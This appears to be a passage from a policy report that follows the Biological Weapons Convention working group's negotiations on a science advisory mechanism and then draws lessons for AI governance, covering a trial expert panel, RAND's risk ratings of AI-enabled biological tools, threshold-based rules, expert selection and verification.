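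About half the draft was green in December 2025, and CBW Events put the figure at roughly 70 per cent in February 2026. During a February day spent mostly on the science mechanism, Russia called the discussion a "first reading" of the text, a description Meyer firmly rejected.

The August session also began badly. Delegations refused to change some paragraphs from yellow to green, although they had accepted the same wording in informal talks. Russia blocked several science paragraphs until others approved a paragraph elsewhere in the report. Only the United States rejected language on geographical representation and gender balance among the experts.

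Smaller groups then made better progress in private. On the last day, 21 August, delegates agreed on the paragraph about the Review Group's topics and on three paragraphs about the composition of the Reporting Committee, including how to replace members who leave early. By the secretariat's count, 93.5 per cent of the whole draft report was then green or yellow.

That figure measures the amount of text, so a short phrase such as "by consensus" hardly affects it. Meyer had set aside three subjects because positions on them were so far apart: the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the yearly Meeting of States Parties, and economic sanctions and trade restrictions. The first two directly affect whether scientific advice could lead to any action between review conferences. Delegates made some progress on trade restrictions before the session closed.

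Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some individual delegates were already wondering whether to pursue the work under the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so scientific advice would not have to wait for a deal on cooperation. But it deals with the use of weapons, so advice on investigating alleged attacks would fit it better than a review of the whole field.

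### What the 2027 conference must decide

The Working Group opened its final session on 7 December 2026 and had five days to adopt a report before its mandate ran out. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Convention still had no permanent body to assess science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that he asked delegates to reach consensus that week and to give the new mechanisms the people and money they need.

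Even a complete report would only be a recommendation. The Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, has to decide whether to establish the science mechanism and the cooperation mechanism together. If it does, it must also choose the Reporting Committee, assign the first topics and approve the budget. Without an agreed report, governments could still bring the draft to the conference, but they would have to reopen its disputes in the same few weeks they have to review the rest of the treaty.

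Meyer told delegates in August that they might need to word their recommendations so that the 2027 conference could put parts of them into effect at once. Otherwise, even if everyone agrees in principle, the conference might only start another process, and states parties would have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032, to act on its results.

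## What the debate offers to the governance of AI

An advisory mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would have to assess AI, because AI tools can help people design proteins and plan experiments. Some researchers also look to the BWC for lessons on governing AI itself, although AI and biotechnology differ in ways that limit the comparison.

### The Trieste trial

The InterAcademy Partnership, the global network of science academies, has already run a trial of the hybrid model with the US National Academies, using AI as the subject. An online meeting in November 2023 stood in for the open forum. It was held twice in one day, with the same agenda, so that people in different time zones could take part. 38 experts from 32 countries then acted as the small panel, meeting in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024.

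The experts heard three briefings and then split into two groups to discuss how AI could help or harm security and international cooperation. A science adviser drafted their report overnight. The organisers thought an established body would take about a month to do the same. According to InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), the participants accepted the draft as an accurate record but did not attempt recommendations.

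The group's most specific finding was that AI-enabled protein design is immediately relevant to the Convention, because the methods that speed up drug discovery could also yield toxic proteins. It suggested that a temporary working group study the subject. It was more cautious about the overall danger, noting that AI produces digital designs and that turning one into a weapon still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. Nobody had reported an attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. The group noted that alarm about AI could distract governments from older threats that may be easier to carry out.

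Some of these findings soon became outdated. The experts reported that protein design tools did not scale up to viruses and microbes, and that models could not generate new hypotheses by reasoning. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, with AI-designed genomes. Five months later, the second International AI Safety Report described AI agents that generated hypotheses and designed experiments. The Trieste group had expected some of the limits to ease and had asked for continuous review of AI. Diplomats who relied on its 2024 findings at the 2027 review conference would be using outdated evidence.

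InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body Procedural Report* (2024) concludes that the hybrid model "is not a political compromise". The organisers believe the open forum refines the topic and the small panel then examines it in depth. Their own record of the discussions gives some reason for doubt. The Trieste groups raised many of the same issues as the online meeting had, so the forum did not narrow the topic much.

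The trial also left out governments, the hardest part of the real mechanism. The academies chose the experts for their scientific credentials and gave them personal name tags to show that they did not represent states. No government could hold up the report or dispute the budget. The organisers then assessed their own trial. The trial is good evidence that scientists from 32 countries can agree on a useful summary in two days, but it cannot show whether governments would let such a panel report an unwelcome finding, or whether anyone would act on it.

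### AI-enabled biological tools in 2026

The most systematic evidence on AI-enabled biological tools comes from a Global Risk Index by RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. These tools are specialised software, such as programs that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains that the researchers found 1,131 tools, selected 57 of the most advanced, and scored each on how much its abilities could help someone do harm and on how mature and available it was.

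RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning that someone should follow up case by case. More than 60 per cent of the Red tools were open source. Developers cannot recall an open-source tool once other people have copied it, so a warning is much less useful after release than before.

The scores are expert judgements of what a tool could contribute to an attack, and they do not show that anyone has tried. Outsiders also have trouble checking them. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. There is good reason not to publish the list, since it would direct an attacker to the most useful programs.

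RAND is now building an observatory that will update the ratings continuously, with public summaries and more detailed assessments for "trusted government audiences". As a private organisation, RAND can decide which governments to trust, but the BWC's Reporting Committee would find this much harder because its reports would go to every state party, including some that accuse each other of running weapons programmes.

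Rating tools one at a time may also miss risks that arise when people combine them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, examines AI agents that can plan a task and operate specialised biological software. Zakaria warns that connecting agents to this software could make misuse easier, since the agent might supply some of the expertise a user would otherwise need.

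In August 2026, RAND published nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that they include protecting sensitive biological tools and datasets, and disrupting access to the materials for a weapon. Governments and companies could adopt many such measures without a decision by the Convention's members in Geneva, which makes the measures a natural subject for shared scientific advice.

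Guterres focused his December 2026 message to the Working Group on AI, warning that new tools were making "the destructive capability of biology more accessible", Hürriyet Daily News reports. The RAND index is better evidence than this appeal to negotiators. It supports his concern about access, though it cannot show how much more likely an attack has become. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, cautions that threats to agriculture and materiel also need attention.

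A standing body would have to assess the benefits of AI too, including for verification. In *Statement on Biological Weapons* (2025), delivered to a UN General Assembly committee, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London argued that AI could help find anomalies in data on biological research and production, but could not replace declarations, consultation and on-site assessment. UNIDIR describes an early project in Hamburg in which researchers use an AI model to detect whether a factory has swapped its usual bacterial strain for another, without exposing confidential details of the process.

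### Who has used the BWC as a model for AI

VERTIC does not appear to have written about how to govern AI. Its 2024 article with King's College London dealt with the narrower subject of AI and bioweapons. An AI treaty would fit VERTIC's mission, which *Building Trust Through Verification* describes as covering international agreements in general, but proposals for one have so far come from others.

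*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, draws on the BWC most directly. It compares the convention with nuclear, chemical and export control agreements to find lessons for AI, and singles out the convention's lack of formal verification and a strong central authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists Garcia, Hickey, Maas, and Scharre and Lamberth among the researchers who have drawn on arms control treaties, including the BWC, when considering possible agreements on military AI.

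Designers of new AI institutions tend to prefer other precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) finds the nuclear and chemical regimes to be the strongest models for binding rules with inspections. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, proposes an AI inspectorate modelled on the chemical weapons organisation. The inspectorate would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

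For these designers, the BWC mainly shows what happens when governments agree on a ban but not on inspectors. Another article in the series, AMC Insights (2026), reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight and calls this a political choice.

The BWC has no end date, and no state party has used its right to withdraw on three months' notice, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Yet the United States and Russia have each accused the other of violations, and Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation. A government that expects to break a treaty undetected has little reason to leave it, so a long list of members is weak evidence that a similar AI agreement would work.

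### Rules based on purpose or on a threshold

The BWC's purpose-based ban is difficult to apply to AI, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose when a company trains it, and its users decide later what to use it for. The Trieste experts faced a similar problem when they asked what a biological weapon looks like once AI is involved. They called AI an enabling tool and noted that combining it with biological research makes intent harder to judge.

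A rule about purpose can still restrain users, but a regulator deciding which models to examine before release needs something measurable. The European Union's AI Act uses training computation, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Developers can calculate how much computation they used, but the threshold may go out of date as training methods improve, much as the League of Nations' experts expected any list of chemicals to. It can also miss specialised biological tools, many of which, as Zakaria points out, need only modest computing power. RAND's ratings follow the danger more closely but depend on expert judgement.

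AI rules could combine the two approaches, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. They would prohibit certain harmful ends in general terms and use thresholds only to choose which models to examine. Scientists could then revise the thresholds without reopening the prohibition. This is probably the debate's most useful treaty-drafting lesson for AI governance, and it does not require governments to ban AI.

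### Who chooses the experts and how often they report

Two international efforts already assess AI, though neither sets rules. The General Assembly created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. They serve in a personal capacity and report every year. The panel does not cover military uses, which leaves state weapons programmes to the BWC and similar forums. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose first edition appeared in January 2025. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the independent writers decide what to publish.

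The BWC draft gives governments more control, because each state would appoint its own expert to the Review Group. However, CBW Events reports that in August 2025 the chair drew partly on the selection process for the chemical weapons board in new text on choosing the Reporting Committee. One advantage of government nominees is that officials may pay more attention to a report their own expert helped to write. The Safety Report's arrangement keeps much of that advantage without giving any government a veto, and it would suit the Reporting Committee well.

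The voting rules matter just as much. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's first members in February 2026 over American objections. Under the BWC's consensus rule, one such objection could have stopped the appointments.

None of the three bodies can rely on a yearly report alone, because companies may replace an AI model within months. The Safety Report therefore had two shorter updates in autumn 2025, between full editions. Speakers at the UNIDIR events in August 2026 likewise recommended reaching diplomats through short briefs and informal briefings. The Reporting Committee could produce something similar between its formal meetings, but it would need permission to publish without waiting for the Review Group's annual meeting.

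### No agreed ban, and evidence in private hands

BWC experts would ask what a new technique means for an existing ban, but AI experts have no such ban to start from. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the convention draws no bright line for the risks of general-purpose models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, but governments have not agreed to a halt.

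An article in War on the Rocks warns that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". The same is true of scientific advice. But states have already agreed to restraint on AI-designed biological weapons, because Article I of the BWC bans them. Governments can therefore ask BWC experts what AI means for that ban without first negotiating a new AI treaty.

Access to evidence is a further difficulty, because the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models hold the training records and internal test results. Government-appointed experts would see little of this material unless the companies cooperated or the law required disclosure. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that participants generally agreed on the need for independent evaluation and more data on how people use AI in practice, but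 that there are obstacles to collecting that data. The BWC offers little guidance on getting such evidence, and the chemical weapons organisation's experience with industry is more useful.

Specialised biological tools are much more dispersed. The 1,131 in RAND's survey came from 76 countries, so their regulators face a problem closer to the BWC's, with many small developers and no obvious place to inspect.

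VERTIC's monitoring research may be more useful for AI governance than the BWC's institutions are. The War on the Rocks article calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Arms control researchers know how to ask what an inspector must observe, who must reveal it, what else the inspection would expose and whether detection would come in time. These questions matter because the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues.

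Analysts could study frontier AI development with the method that VERTIC and King's College London applied to imagined biological weapons programmes. They would map the steps towards a model, from buying chips and securing electricity to the training run, and look for signs at each step. The method might work better there than in biology, because the largest training runs all need huge numbers of specialised chips. It would work less well for a small biological AI tool that one laboratory can train on public data.
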